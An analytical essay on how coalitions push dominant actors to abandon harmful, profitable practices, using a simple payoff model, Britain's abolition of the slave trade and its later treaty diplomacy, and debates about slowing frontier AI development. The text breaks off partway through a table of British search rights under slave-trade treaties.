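# How a coalition can pressure a dominant actor to abandon a harmful but profitable practice

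## Why dominant actors keep harmful practices, and what pressure can change

Powerful states and companies sometimes give up a profitable practice because others object to the harm it does. The standard example is Britain, which left the Atlantic slave trade in 1807. British ships had carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805 (Kaufmann and Pape, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, 1999). After Britain left, American, French, Spanish and other traders took over its markets.

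A *dominant actor* is a state or company with the largest share of a practice, or the clearest lead in it. The groups that press it to stop often form a *coalition*. These groups can include campaigners, employees, customers, legislators and other states, who can want the same change for different reasons.

A similar dispute now concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories say they are turning to a government because every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

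Success in such a campaign can mean that the leader stops, that total harm falls, or that the change lasts. The first does not guarantee the other two, though people often assume it does. If the leader stops while its rivals carry on the same business, the harm hardly changes. Harm can also fall without anyone stopping, if a modest limit covers the whole trade. Even then, the reduction can disappear a few years later, once campaigners move on or prices rise.

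### What stopping costs the leader

Suppose a practice earns the dominant actor 100 a year. If the actor stopped, it would lose 40 of this regardless of what its competitors did. It would lose the other 60 only if competitors still offered the practice, because customers who want it would switch to them and take their other orders too.

If the leader stopped, a *substitute*, meaning a less harmful product or method, would bring in 30. Stopping would also end the campaign pressure, which costs the leader 50 through lost sales, departing staff and quarrels with legislators for as long as the practice continues. Stopping is therefore worth 80 to the leader but costs 100, so the leader continues the practice.

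Now suppose that somebody subjects the rivals to the same limit, by treaty, law, trade measure, payment or force. This is *binding rivals*. The 60 stays with the leader, stopping costs only 40, and 80 is more than 40. The leader stops, although the campaign is no stronger and the substitute no better than before. In general, the leader stops when

substitute + pressure > unavoidable loss + loss to rivals.

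The coalition does not have to bind rivals completely. If rivals can take only 30 of the 60, stopping costs the leader 70, and it already prefers to stop. In this example, the leader breaks even when the limit keeps a third of the 60 from moving to rivals. A coalition that cannot reach the rivals has to close the gap of 20 another way, by raising the pressure above 70 or finding a substitute worth more than 50.

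By the same arithmetic, the change may not last. Suppose the campaign ends and the pressure drops to zero, but the rivals remain bound. The substitute earns 30, while the old practice would earn at least 40, and probably more, since the leader would now be the only one offering it. Unless a law prevents it or the substitute has improved, the leader has a reason to go back.

Nobody in a real dispute knows these figures exactly. The 60 is the hardest to check because it is a forecast of what other people will do, and a leader that wants to continue the practice has a reason to make that forecast high.

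### Replacement

*Replacement* occurs when rivals take over the business that the leader gives up, so the harm continues. If they pick up 80 of every 100 units, the leader's withdrawal eliminates only 20 percent of the harm it used to cause. If the leader had half the trade, total harm falls by 10 percent. Rivals may also be more careless. If each of their units does a quarter more harm, 80 units do as much damage as the original 100.

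The 60 in the payoff example is profit that the leader loses, while this 80 is activity that continues somewhere else. A competitor can take over most of a trade at thin margins, or only the most profitable part of it. So a campaign can make it cheap for a leader to stop and still achieve little, or it can achieve a lot even though stopping is expensive for the leader.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a replacement argument about itself in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by one company would change the front-runner but accomplish little else. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, which favours its carrying on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) partly supports it with an economic model of three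 competing AI companies. In the model, restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule binding all three, but substantial restraint by one does lead the others to slow down partway. If the restraint is small, rivals slow down when the commercial prize for winning is large compared with what each company keeps anyway, and speed up when it is small.

### Conditional commitments

A leader that cannot bind its rivals can still promise to stop or slow down if named rivals do the same. This *conditional commitment* requires nothing of the leader until the rivals act. In the payoff example, the leader would keep its promise once the rivals had stopped, because stopping would be worth 80 to it and continuing only 40. Without the campaign, stopping would be worth only the substitute's 30, so the leader would prefer to continue even after all its rivals had stopped, and its promise would be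 empty. A conditional commitment therefore needs outside pressure behind it, or some other reason for the leader to want the joint outcome.

There may be such a reason in frontier AI. The payoff example puts all the harm on other people, which is roughly right for the slave trade, but an AI catastrophe would also harm the developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on even when all the others hold back, so a promise doesn't work without enforcement. If each party would rather hold back provided the others do, they face an assurance problem instead, which a credible promise can solve. Two recent models differ on which of these games describes frontier AI.

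In Gan's model each company weighs only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, while it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. With N companies, a racing company accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival helps in winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three companies, with r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3 percent. A common rule chosen for the companies' joint benefit would require only r, or 0.25 percent. The racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, against 69 under the common rule. At that slower pace each of them would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge would not hold. These figures are illustrations: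 Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and set κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result for two profit-seeking firms. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms run the risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms hold back without any government. In between, both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing for ever when

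λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the constant rate of disaster that would be as dangerous as a race, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance together. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing.

Much of the disagreement comes from how firms can respond when one of them cheats. Gan's companies each fix one level of research for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can respond at any moment, which makes cheating less attractive. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, so verification matters a great deal even where the danger is shared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race between the United States and China, is closer to Gan in finding that voluntary pause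 agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It adds that a credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries, and agreement on what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Because so many of these conditions are unmet, the commitment requires no change from the company today. Anthropic has also made at least one unconditional commitment. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Critics also worry about a joint slowdown,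 and Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of the companies already in front.

### The levers

The means of pressure that a coalition can use act on different parts of the sum.

| Lever | Number it mainly moves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Public campaigns | Pressure (50), up | Bad publicity and the threat of legislation make it costlier to carry on |
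| Boycotts | Pressure (50), up | Buyers stay away while the practice continues |
| Employee refusal | Pressure (50), up | The leader has to replace skilled people or do the work less well |
| Customer demands | Pressure (50), up; loss to rivals (60), down if buyers ask the same of every supplier | Large buyers make the change a condition of purchase |
| Law | Pressure (50), up; loss to rivals (60), down for rivals under the same law | Penalties fall on anyone in the jurisdiction who continues |
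| Trade measures | Loss to rivals (60), down | Rivals who keep the practice lose access to a market |
| Treaties | Loss to rivals (60), down | Other states put their own companies under the same limit |

Campaigns, boycotts and employee refusal mostly hurt the company they target. They do little to rivals the public has never heard of, and a boycott may send customers to those rivals. Customer demands can affect more companies. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* describes how activists went after the supply and distribution chains of companies that would have taken too many resources to target directly or had little to fear from a campaign. This exposed many more companies to pressure, and more of them began to regulate themselves to avoid becoming targets.

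A national law applies to all competitors at home but can shift business to those abroad, so trade measures and treaties are often proposed next. None of the seven levers directly raises the substitute's 30. Research and investment do, although a ban with a known starting date gives companies a reason to invest.

A common limit also has to cover the practice that causes the harm. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

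### Pressure from abroad

Activists whose government blocks them sometimes seek help abroad. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described this route, now known as the *boomerang pattern*, in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). As E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it, the activists ask international organisations for help, those organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions, and these press the actors responsible for the blockage, so the campaign returns to the country with more force. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) adds a reverse version, in which international groups that meet an obstacle recruit local activists.

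In the payoff example, the boomerang raises the 50 from outside. It should work best on a government that needs something from the foreigners, like aid, trade or good standing, and a dominant state often needs these less than other states do. Change can also come by other routes. Kaufmann and Pape find that the boomerang played almost no part in Britain's decisions against the slave trade, which they trace to religious reformers and close party politics at home.

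### What dominance changes

A dominant actor has the most to lose. Its profit from the practice is large, whole towns or departments may depend on that money, and every rival has an interest in seeing the leader withdraw. But a leader also has means that a small competitor lacks, such as a big market it can close to others, money to pay them, a navy, or technical standards that the rest of the industry must follow. Britain used several of these after 1807 to "cajole, bribe, and, where possible, coerce" other slave-trading nations, in the words of Kaufmann and Pape.

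The leader's interest also reverses once it has stopped the practice. The 60 that was its best argument against the campaign is now money going to competitors, and even people who fought the change may want rivals to be bound by it too. British West Indian planters, whose foreign competitors went on importing slaves, came to support aggressive action against the foreign slave trades.

How long a leader can hold back before its rivals do, without losing its position, depends partly on its *lead*, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. In Gan's illustration, an AI company one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level. A company that far ahead could slow down for some months and still be in front, but a company only a few weeks ahead could not.

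### The choice of cases

Besides the slave trade, four cases fit the problem well enough to compare: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer; bribes that companies pay to foreign officials; soy from cleared Amazon land; and AI companies' work for armed forces. In each case, the practice was profitable, much of the harm fell on outsiders, and competitors could take over at least part of the business. The cases differ in how far anyone restrained those competitors. Britain used treaties and warships, an international ban applied to the CFC makers, the United States passed a bribery law and then pressed other countries to copy it, and the grain traders acted together. Over military AI, employees and customers have mostly pressed one company at a time.

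Apart from military AI, these cases are largely successes, which is a real weakness in the evidence. Historians seldom study campaigns that collapse early. Kaufmann and Pape say they chose Britain because its effort was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, and they know of no other case that clearly qualifies as costly moral action. Famous cases can show how a leader came to stop, but they are poor evidence of how often pressure works. Statistical studies of boycotts that include failures are a better guide to that.

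## How campaigners ended Britain's slave trade, 1787–1807

In 1783 a London court considered an insurance claim over the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown 133 Africans overboard. Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, remarked that in law it was the same as if horses had been thrown overboard. That year the Quakers, a small Protestant sect, sent Parliament its first petition for abolition, which the House of Commons dismissed. Morgan (2010) uses both episodes in *Ending the Slave Trade* to show how improbable abolition looked at the time, but in 1807 the Commons voted for it by 283 to 16.

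The slave trade was flourishing when Britain abolished it, so economic failure doesn't explain the change. According to Kaufmann and Pape, Britain's share of the Atlantic slave trade was already more than half and still rising, and its colonies' share of the world's sugar production, which stood at 55 percent in 1805–06, was rising too. West Indian sugar alone was worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income.

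*Beyond and against capitalism* (Stamatov, 2014) estimates that slave voyages normally earned investors a little under 10 percent. After 1750, anyone with enough money could invest in one. Much more business depended on the voyages indirectly. English workshops made the goods that captains exchanged for slaves, London brokerage houses handled the credit, and merchants re-exported the sugar. A ban would therefore hurt many people who had never owned a share in a slave ship.

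### The committee and its target

The London Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade formed in 1787 to coordinate local groups. Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, did almost all the organising and gave almost all the money, with Quakers contributing a large share. Dissenters avoided public leadership, partly because many of them also wanted political reforms that frightened the ruling class. The movement's best-known figures, Thomas Clarkson and William Wilberforce, were conservative Anglicans. Clarkson investigated the trade and travelled to organise support, while Wilberforce led the cause in the Commons.

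Quaker reformers first had to persuade other Quakers. Some Quakers in America had owned slaves, and many of the richest British Quakers were merchants reluctant to start a political fight. Stamatov describes how a minority of religious reformers gradually took over the governing bodies of the Society of Friends and pressed the merchants to join them. One of the merchants, the printer James Phillips, then used his business contacts to recruit supporters outside the sect.

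The committee decided to attack the slave trade rather than slavery itself. Clarkson later gave two main reasons. If planters could buy no more Africans, he argued, they would have to feed their slaves better, punish them less and help them raise children. He also argued that Parliament clearly had the right to regulate commerce, but that its right to interfere inside the colonies was questionable. A bill against the trade also left the planters' existing property untouched.

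The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that most abolitionists didn't describe ending the slave trade as a first step towards emancipation, though it can look like one today. They hoped it would start a gradual improvement, but they were wrong about how planters would respond.

Campaigners divided the planters by attacking the slave trade rather than slavery itself, which all of them would have united to defend. Planters on the older islands, where some slave populations had begun to grow naturally, needed few new Africans, and a ban would raise the value of the slaves they already owned. Morgan quotes a Barbadian attorney who said in 1801 that he would as soon advise throwing money into the sea as buying Africans. Planters on newer frontiers such as Demerara, however, needed many.

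### Evidence, sugar and petitions

Clarkson spent much of his time looking for witnesses. His *History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition* (1808) describes a tour in 1788–89 on which he set up local committees and had great difficulty obtaining evidence. The Privy Council, the king's body of advisers, was then holding an inquiry into the trade, and the abolitionists had to leave many of their witnesses unexamined.

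Some of the evidence concerned British sailors. Defenders of the trade called it a nursery for seamen, whom the navy needed in wartime, and abolitionists replied that it was their graveyard. This argument could appeal to people who cared little about Africans.

Clarkson also carried a chest of African goods around the country, with samples of hardwoods, ivory, pepper, rice, indigo and cotton, to promote trade in these goods as a substitute for the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape find that this new trade never grew as hoped. Morgan thinks the promise of it still mattered, because it made abolition look less risky when Parliament had to decide.

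Other methods were new to British politics. The committee's supporters circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people in its hold, and Josiah Wedgwood's pottery made medallions of a kneeling slave asking "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Debating societies discussed the slave trade. ZNetwork's *The Blood-sweetened Beverage* describes one debate advertised as including a speech by a former slave, probably the writer Olaudah Equiano, and another at which a woman spoke. These may have been the first public speeches in Britain by a black person or a woman outside religious meetings.

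After the Commons rejected abolition in 1791, campaigners asked households to stop buying West Indian sugar. Anyone could take part, including the large majority who had no vote. The boycott did the planters no lasting commercial damage, since the West Indian share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07. It was more useful as publicity. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), written for campaigners against animal farming, counts sugar as a good symbol of the problem but advises using consumer action in open support of a political campaign.

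Petitions put the most direct pressure on Parliament. In 1788 local committees sent 102 petitions, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of Britain's adult men. Contemporaries pointed out that more people had signed than had voted for the Parliament that received the petitions.

Some signatories expected abolition to hurt their own business. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned for it although they thought it would reduce their exports to Africa.

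### Why Parliament still refused

Few members of Parliament were firmly committed to either side. Wilberforce could count on about thirty in the Commons, whom opponents mocked as "the Saints". The planters and merchants had a core of twenty to thirty-six members from 1796 to 1807. Most of the rest had to weigh public opinion against their respect for property and their fear of damaging the empire. The House of Lords was harder to win over, because the Tories, the conservatives who usually governed, had an overwhelming majority there and did not have to face voters.

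In 1792 the Commons reversed its position of the previous year and voted by a large majority to end the trade, though only gradually, with the ban to begin in 1796. The petitions had helped. The slave revolt that began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the richest French sugar colony, also helped at first, because abolitionists could argue that France had caused it by importing so many Africans just beforehand. The Lords never approved the measure, and a further attempt in 1793 also failed.

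The two sides may have been closer in 1792 than they appear, only four years apart on when the ban should begin. Morgan cites an influential report that the Society of West India Planters and Merchants would have accepted the vote if the ban had begun in 1800 instead of 1796. The trade continued until 1807.

The French Revolution then made every kind of reform look dangerous. Clarkson had visited Paris in 1789 to work with French abolitionists, and a pamphlet of late 1792 accused him and Wilberforce of being Jacobins, the French radicals. Britain went to war with France in 1793, and when the French government outlawed slavery in its colonies in February 1794, abolition looked like the enemy's policy. Reports of killing and economic ruin in Saint-Domingue also reduced sympathy for the movement.

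The government arrested the leaders of most reform groups, banned meetings of more than fifty people, opened letters, and widened the definitions of treason and sedition. But it left religious organisations alone, and abolition depended on them. The prime minister, William Pitt, let Wilberforce introduce bill after bill and voted for them, but never made abolition government policy. Several bills lost narrowly in the Commons in the later 1790s. In 1804 a bill passed the Commons by 69 votes to 36 but failed in the Lords, according to Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*.

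By then the British state was itself buying slaves. So many white troops were dying in the Caribbean, mostly of disease, that from the mid-1790s the army formed twelve regiments of slave soldiers. It bought most of the men from transatlantic traders and became the largest single purchaser of newly arrived Africans.

Ministers also had to consider that other countries might take over Britain's share of the trade, above all France, whose plantations would then get the labour that British ones no longer could. Evidence about conditions on the ships could not answer this objection.

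### The wartime bill of 1806

The war that had stalled abolition later removed part of this objection. Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, which allowed British abolitionists to present their cause as patriotic. His army failed to recover Saint-Domingue, which became independent Haiti in 1804, and the British navy destroyed much of the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805. These defeats left France poorly placed to pick up any trade that Britain dropped, although American, Spanish and Portuguese traders remained competitors. No treaty bound France, so the effect might last only as long as the war.

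Pitt died in January 1806. Lord Grenville then formed a coalition ministry dominated by Charles James Fox's Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two aristocratic parties. Grenville and Fox both wanted abolition. They began with a limited bill and defended it as a war measure.

British traders were helping to build up competing plantations by supplying slaves to foreign colonies and to islands that Britain had captured and would probably return at the peace. Supporters of the bill could now answer the standard fear that foreigners would gain if Britain left the trade by pointing out that they were already gaining from Britain's part in it. Supporters had used the same reasoning in August 1805 to obtain a government order restricting slave imports into captured colonies. The order still allowed imports to replace slaves who died, up to three a year for every hundred.

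*An Act to prevent the Importation of Slaves*, which became law on 23 May 1806, turned this order into a much broader ban. From 1 January 1807 British subjects could not carry slaves to any foreign colony or, beyond the small licensed number, to captured ones. The act also covered the support that a trader might offer from a distance:

| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Shipping or landing slaves unlawfully | Loss of the ship and the slaves, and £50 for each slave |
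| Putting money, goods or ships into a banned voyage, or lending for one | Double the value |
| Insuring a banned voyage | £500, and the policy is void |

Without the act's rules on credit and insurance, a Liverpool merchant could have officially left the trade and kept financing the same voyages under a foreign flag. The act made such help illegal, although foreigners could still replace his capital with their own.

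Morgan estimates that the trade to foreign and conquered colonies made up about three-quarters of British slaving at the time. Discovering Bristol puts the share between two-thirds and three-quarters. Kaufmann and Pape describe the act as abolishing the trade to captured French possessions, but its wording is much broader.

Accounts differ on whether the bill's opponents understood what it would do. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*, Wilberforce and his allies deliberately paid the bill little attention, and it passed its early readings almost unnoticed. Discovering Bristol also says that few of the trade's supporters grasped how much they would lose. But Kaufmann and Pape call the argument that the bill was a war measure a thin pretence that fooled no one. When a peer accused Grenville of bringing in abolition in disguise, he replied that if so he would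 be glad "not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. UK Parliament adds that opponents had understood the bill by its third reading, and they still could not stop it. The abolitionists probably avoided some early fights by handling the bill quietly, but they won the votes because the government supported them and patriotic members found their argument hard to oppose.

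### Abolition in 1807

In July 1806 Parliament passed a second, smaller measure (listed in *Acts of Parliament on slavery and the slave trade*). For two years, only ships that already worked in the slave trade or were contracted to do so could leave British ports to collect slaves. This stopped merchants from adding ships for a last rush of voyages while Parliament debated a full ban.

An election in November strengthened the Whigs. Even voters in Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, replaced their long-serving MP Banastre Tarleton, a well-known defender of the trade, with a candidate who favoured abolition. Clarkson had meanwhile toured the local committees again to organise new petitions.

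Grenville introduced the full bill in the Lords himself on 2 January 1807. Pitt had supported abolition only as an individual, so this was the first time a government had staked its authority on ending the whole trade. The Lords, who had blocked abolition for fifteen years, approved the second reading by 100 votes to 34. The London Committee rented a house in Downing Street to lobby the Commons, which voted 283 to 16 for the bill on 23 February after ten hours of debate. The bill became law on 25 March.

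The 1807 act prohibited British subjects from trading in slaves, closed the West Indian colonies to new slaves, and barred foreign slavers from British ports. It took effect on 1 May 1807, though ships that had already left could deliver slaves until 1 March 1808. The 1806 act had already ended most of the business, so the 1807 act removed only about a quarter to a third of what the traders had once defended, which must have made the final vote easier.

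### Was the trade already in decline?

For a long time the best-known explanation for abolition was economic. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian colonies had declined after the American Revolution, as soil became exhausted, costs rose and sugar prices fell, and that Britain gave up slavery once its capitalists no longer needed it. If Williams was right, we can learn little from abolition about how to move a dominant actor, because slavery was already losing its value to Britain.

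Drescher (1977) replied in *Econocide* that public mobilisation had forced Britain to damage a system near the height of its potential. He tested the argument with the same kind of overseas trade statistics that Williams had used. According to The New York Review of Books, trade in both directions between Britain and the West Indies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The West Indian share of British trade began its long decline only well after Parliament had cut off the supply of enslaved Africans.

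Most historians now side with Drescher on this point, but his *Antislavery Debates* (2011) lists Selwyn Carrington and David Beck Ryden among the dissenters. The decline story is partly true. Hurricanes hit the islands in the 1780s, and the older islands struggled against foreign competition. These problems explain why some planters fought abolition less hard than others, but not why Parliament ended a trade that was growing overall.

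Later scholars still gave capitalism a role in abolition, without claiming that slavery had become unprofitable. David Brion Davis argued that industrial employers favoured an ideology of wage labour, which made slavery look archaic. Thomas Haskell thought that long-distance commerce had taught people to see the distant consequences of their actions, and so to feel responsible for strangers.

Stamatov objects that industrialists and merchants in France and later in Catalonia supported slavery. Slave traders ran some of the most complicated long-distance businesses of the age, yet none joined the abolitionists. Commerce may have given campaigners contacts and skills, but it didn't determine which side people took.

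### Religion and the "saintly logroll"

Kaufmann and Pape start with why people like the Sheffield cutlers opposed the trade. Many Dissenters believed that God punishes nations as well as individuals, and many saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as such a punishment. In 1807, with Britain still at war, the abolitionist James Stephen told readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the cause of God's anger.

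Dissenters also had their own grievances. The law barred them from universities and public offices, and they saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church of England as parts of one corrupt system. Someone who believed all this would think that losing exports mattered little by comparison. On this view, the campaign aimed to save England as much as to help Africans.

The thirty Saints were too few to pass a law by themselves. Larger parties helped them because abolition was popular and supporting it made a party look responsive to the public. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes to pass each other's favourite measures. The Saints had little to offer in return, because they would not compromise on the slave trade and agreed on almost nothing else.

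Abolition was also a safe concession for conservatives because it hurt mainly planters overseas and a few merchants, while wider voting rights or equality for Catholics would have changed who held power at home. For the Whigs, it was the reform that met the least resistance.

Kaufmann and Pape expect such an alliance when the ruling group feels insecure and would gain legitimacy from the cause. It also helps if the activists could plausibly join more than one party. If only one party could ever satisfy them, they have less bargaining power, because the other party gains nothing by courting them.

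Kaufmann and Pape's theory explains well why abolition overtook other reforms, but it explains less well why abolition came in 1807. They say that the Tory elite accepted it then to repair its reputation, but the ministry that passed it was mostly Whig. They derived the theory from this one case and acknowledge that the case cannot show how far the theory applies elsewhere.

### Foreign influence and chance

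A rival school in international relations credits the spread of universal moral ideals, helped by activists who work across borders. Some of this happened at the start. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, borrowed from the American Quaker Anthony Benezet in his attack on slavery, and two American Quakers brought the petition of 1783. Kaufmann and Pape accept this but find almost no useful foreign help afterwards. They judge that the movement needed more than ten years to recover from the damage done by the French connection.

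Morgan's account includes other international influences. Equiano, a former slave, brought the *Zong* case to the abolitionist Granville Sharp. Slaves revolted on about one in ten Atlantic voyages. The revolution in Saint-Domingue first helped the British movement, then held it back, and finally weakened France enough to make abolition safer. Hardly any of this involved foreign campaigners lobbying Parliament, so it doesn't contradict Kaufmann and Pape's finding about activist networks. But it is evidence against explaining abolition by English religion and party politics alone.

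Brown asks why there was a campaign at all, since many people had long known that slavery was cruel and had done nothing about it. In his view, the American Revolution changed this by dividing the empire's political elite. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so a subject that nearly everyone had found convenient to ignore became a political weapon. Brown claims only that the Revolution created the conditions for abolitionism, not that it caused it.

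He also thinks the outcome was far from inevitable. Without British pressure, he says, slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. Morgan thinks it is an exaggeration to call the outcome a mere historical accident, because Denmark, the United States and Haiti ended their slave trades at about the same time, which suggests broader forces were at work.

The comparison between Britain and Denmark, the United States and Haiti is weaker than it looks. Denmark passed its ban in 1792 partly because it expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then press smaller countries to follow. The United States is better evidence, since its colonies had begun to restrict slave imports before the Revolution. But it carried a small share of the trade, and most of its planters did not fear a ban because their slave population was growing without imports. Haiti differed from Britain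 because its people had freed themselves from slavery.

These cases make it likely that some states would have left the trade anyway. They are much weaker evidence that the state with the largest share would have. By Kaufmann and Pape's count, Tories controlled the British government for all but a year and a half of the forty-six years from 1784 to 1830. Both acts passed during that year and a half, and Grenville's ministry fell over Catholic rights a few weeks after the second.

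## How Britain pressed other states to end their slave trades, 1807–1867

When Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, abolitionists expected the other Atlantic powers to follow soon. But by Kaufmann and Pape's figures, traders still shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, down from about 771,000 in the 1790s. Britain had carried about half the trade, so a fall of only a third suggests that other traders took over a good part of what it gave up. Britain's ban was also not the only cause of the fall, since the United States banned slave imports in 1808.

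The war with Napoleon at first hid the problem of other states' slave trades. The naval historian Lambert points out that in 1807 very few ships crossed the Atlantic that were not British or working in Britain's interests. Martinez's *Antislavery Courts* (2008) gives the number of slave voyages that British courts tried each year and their share of all known voyages. Her figures imply that known voyages roughly tripled, from about 70 in 1808 to about 210 in 1816.

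This replacement hurt British sugar planters, who could no longer buy Africans while their competitors could. In the thirty-five years after Britain banned the trade, sugar production fell by nearly 25 percent in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210 percent in the competing slave economies. Britain's share of world production dropped from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850. The ban was only part of the reason, because Parliament also freed the slaves in British colonies between 1833 and 1838, and sugar grown by free workers cost more.

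A ship's flag largely determined whose law applied to it at sea, and traders could change flags or falsify their papers. Some British subjects went on trading under foreign flags, and British ports still fitted out slave ships. In 1824 Parliament made slave trading by British subjects piracy. To act against foreign traders, Britain needed either a war or the consent of their governments.

### Searches in wartime

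Britain was at war until 1815, so the law of nations let it stop ships on the high seas to look for enemy goods. The navy also used this right against slavers. In 1808 a British warship captured the *Amedie*, an American ship carrying 105 slaves to Cuba. The British appeal court presumed the slave trade illegal unless the owner's own country allowed it. The United States had banned the trade, so the owner lost the ship and the captives went free. In 1814 British courts tried about a fifth of all known slave voyages.

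Britain's wartime right to stop foreign ships ended with the Napoleonic Wars. In December 1817 a British court overturned the seizure of a French slaver, *Le Louis*, although France had by then banned the trade. The judge, Sir William Scott, held that Britain could not free Africa "by trampling on the independence of other states". British courts tried only 2 percent of known slaving voyages that year. Although Britain had the strongest navy in the world, it now needed a treaty with each country whose ships it wanted to stop.

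### The Vienna declaration and the payments

In 1814 the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, came home from Paris with a peace treaty that let France resume the slave trade for five years. About 750,000 of Britain's twelve million people signed petitions against it. Castlereagh had opposed the 1807 act and thought it wrong to force abolition on other nations. "Morals were never well taught by the sword," he wrote. But the petitions left him little choice, so he offered France money or a West Indian island in return for immediate abolition, and France refused both.

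He then took the matter to the Congress of Vienna, where the European powers were settling the peace. Russia, Austria and Prussia supported him and had little to lose because they had no large overseas empires. France, Spain and Portugal resisted. The declaration of 8 February 1815 condemned the trade as "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality" but let each state choose when to end it. Martinez calls the declaration soft law at best and "cheap talk" at worst.

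The renewed war achieved more with France than the congress had. Napoleon escaped from exile and banned the French slave trade in March 1815, apparently to win British support. After his defeat at Waterloo, the restored king issued his own ban.

Britain had more success buying agreement from states that needed money. In January 1815 Portugal agreed to stop trading slaves north of the equator. In return Britain promised £300,000, officially as compensation for ships it had wrongly seized, and cancelled what remained of a £600,000 loan. Most of Portugal's slave trade went to Brazil, south of the equator, so the ban did not apply to it.

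Spain turned down a British loan of ten million Spanish dollars in 1814, but in 1817 it accepted £400,000 and promised to end the trade throughout its empire by May 1820. Britain's payments to Spain and Portugal were far less than either country would lose by ending the trade, and both went on tolerating it. Britain had not made the money depend on enforcement, and for years afterwards its diplomats reminded the two governments that they had been paid in advance.

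### Search treaties and mixed courts

The agreements of 1817 with Spain and Portugal, and a similar one with the Netherlands, also let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships on reasonable suspicion of carrying slaves. A *mixed court*, with a judge from each country, decided whether a capture was lawful. If the judges disagreed, a lottery chose an arbitrator from one of the two countries to cast the deciding vote, and nobody could appeal. The first courts sat at Freetown in Sierra Leone, Havana, Rio de Janeiro and Suriname.

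These courts gave foreign governments some protection against British officers and judges acting alone. But British ships made nearly all the captures, and other countries were slow to replace judges who died of tropical diseases. The Anglo-Brazilian court at Sierra Leone heard 109 cases, and British judges decided 81 of them without a Brazilian judge. In the other 28, the two judges agreed 18 times. Each time they disagreed, the arbitrator sided with the judge from his own country.

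In the courts for which Martinez gives results, judges condemned 567 ships, 484 of them in Sierra Leone, and released 56. The courts at Rio released 14 of the 39 ships they judged. *Slave Trade on Trial*, a later essay by Martinez, estimates that the courts freed almost 80,000 people. Most of them settled in Sierra Leone. Some of those freed in Cuba and Brazil went into apprenticeships that differed little from slavery.

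*International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition* shows from four cases at Sierra Leone that the courts could free captives only if the navy had searched and seized the ship lawfully. The courts did not consider whether the captives had a right to be free. Whether the search and seizure were lawful depended on what the ship's own government had agreed to.

| Flag | What British warships could do under treaty |
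|---|---|
| Spain | Seize ships carrying slaves in any latitude from 1820, and empty ships equipped for slaves from 1835 |
| Portugal | Seize ships carrying slaves north of the equator only, until a broader treaty in 1842 that also covered empty ships |
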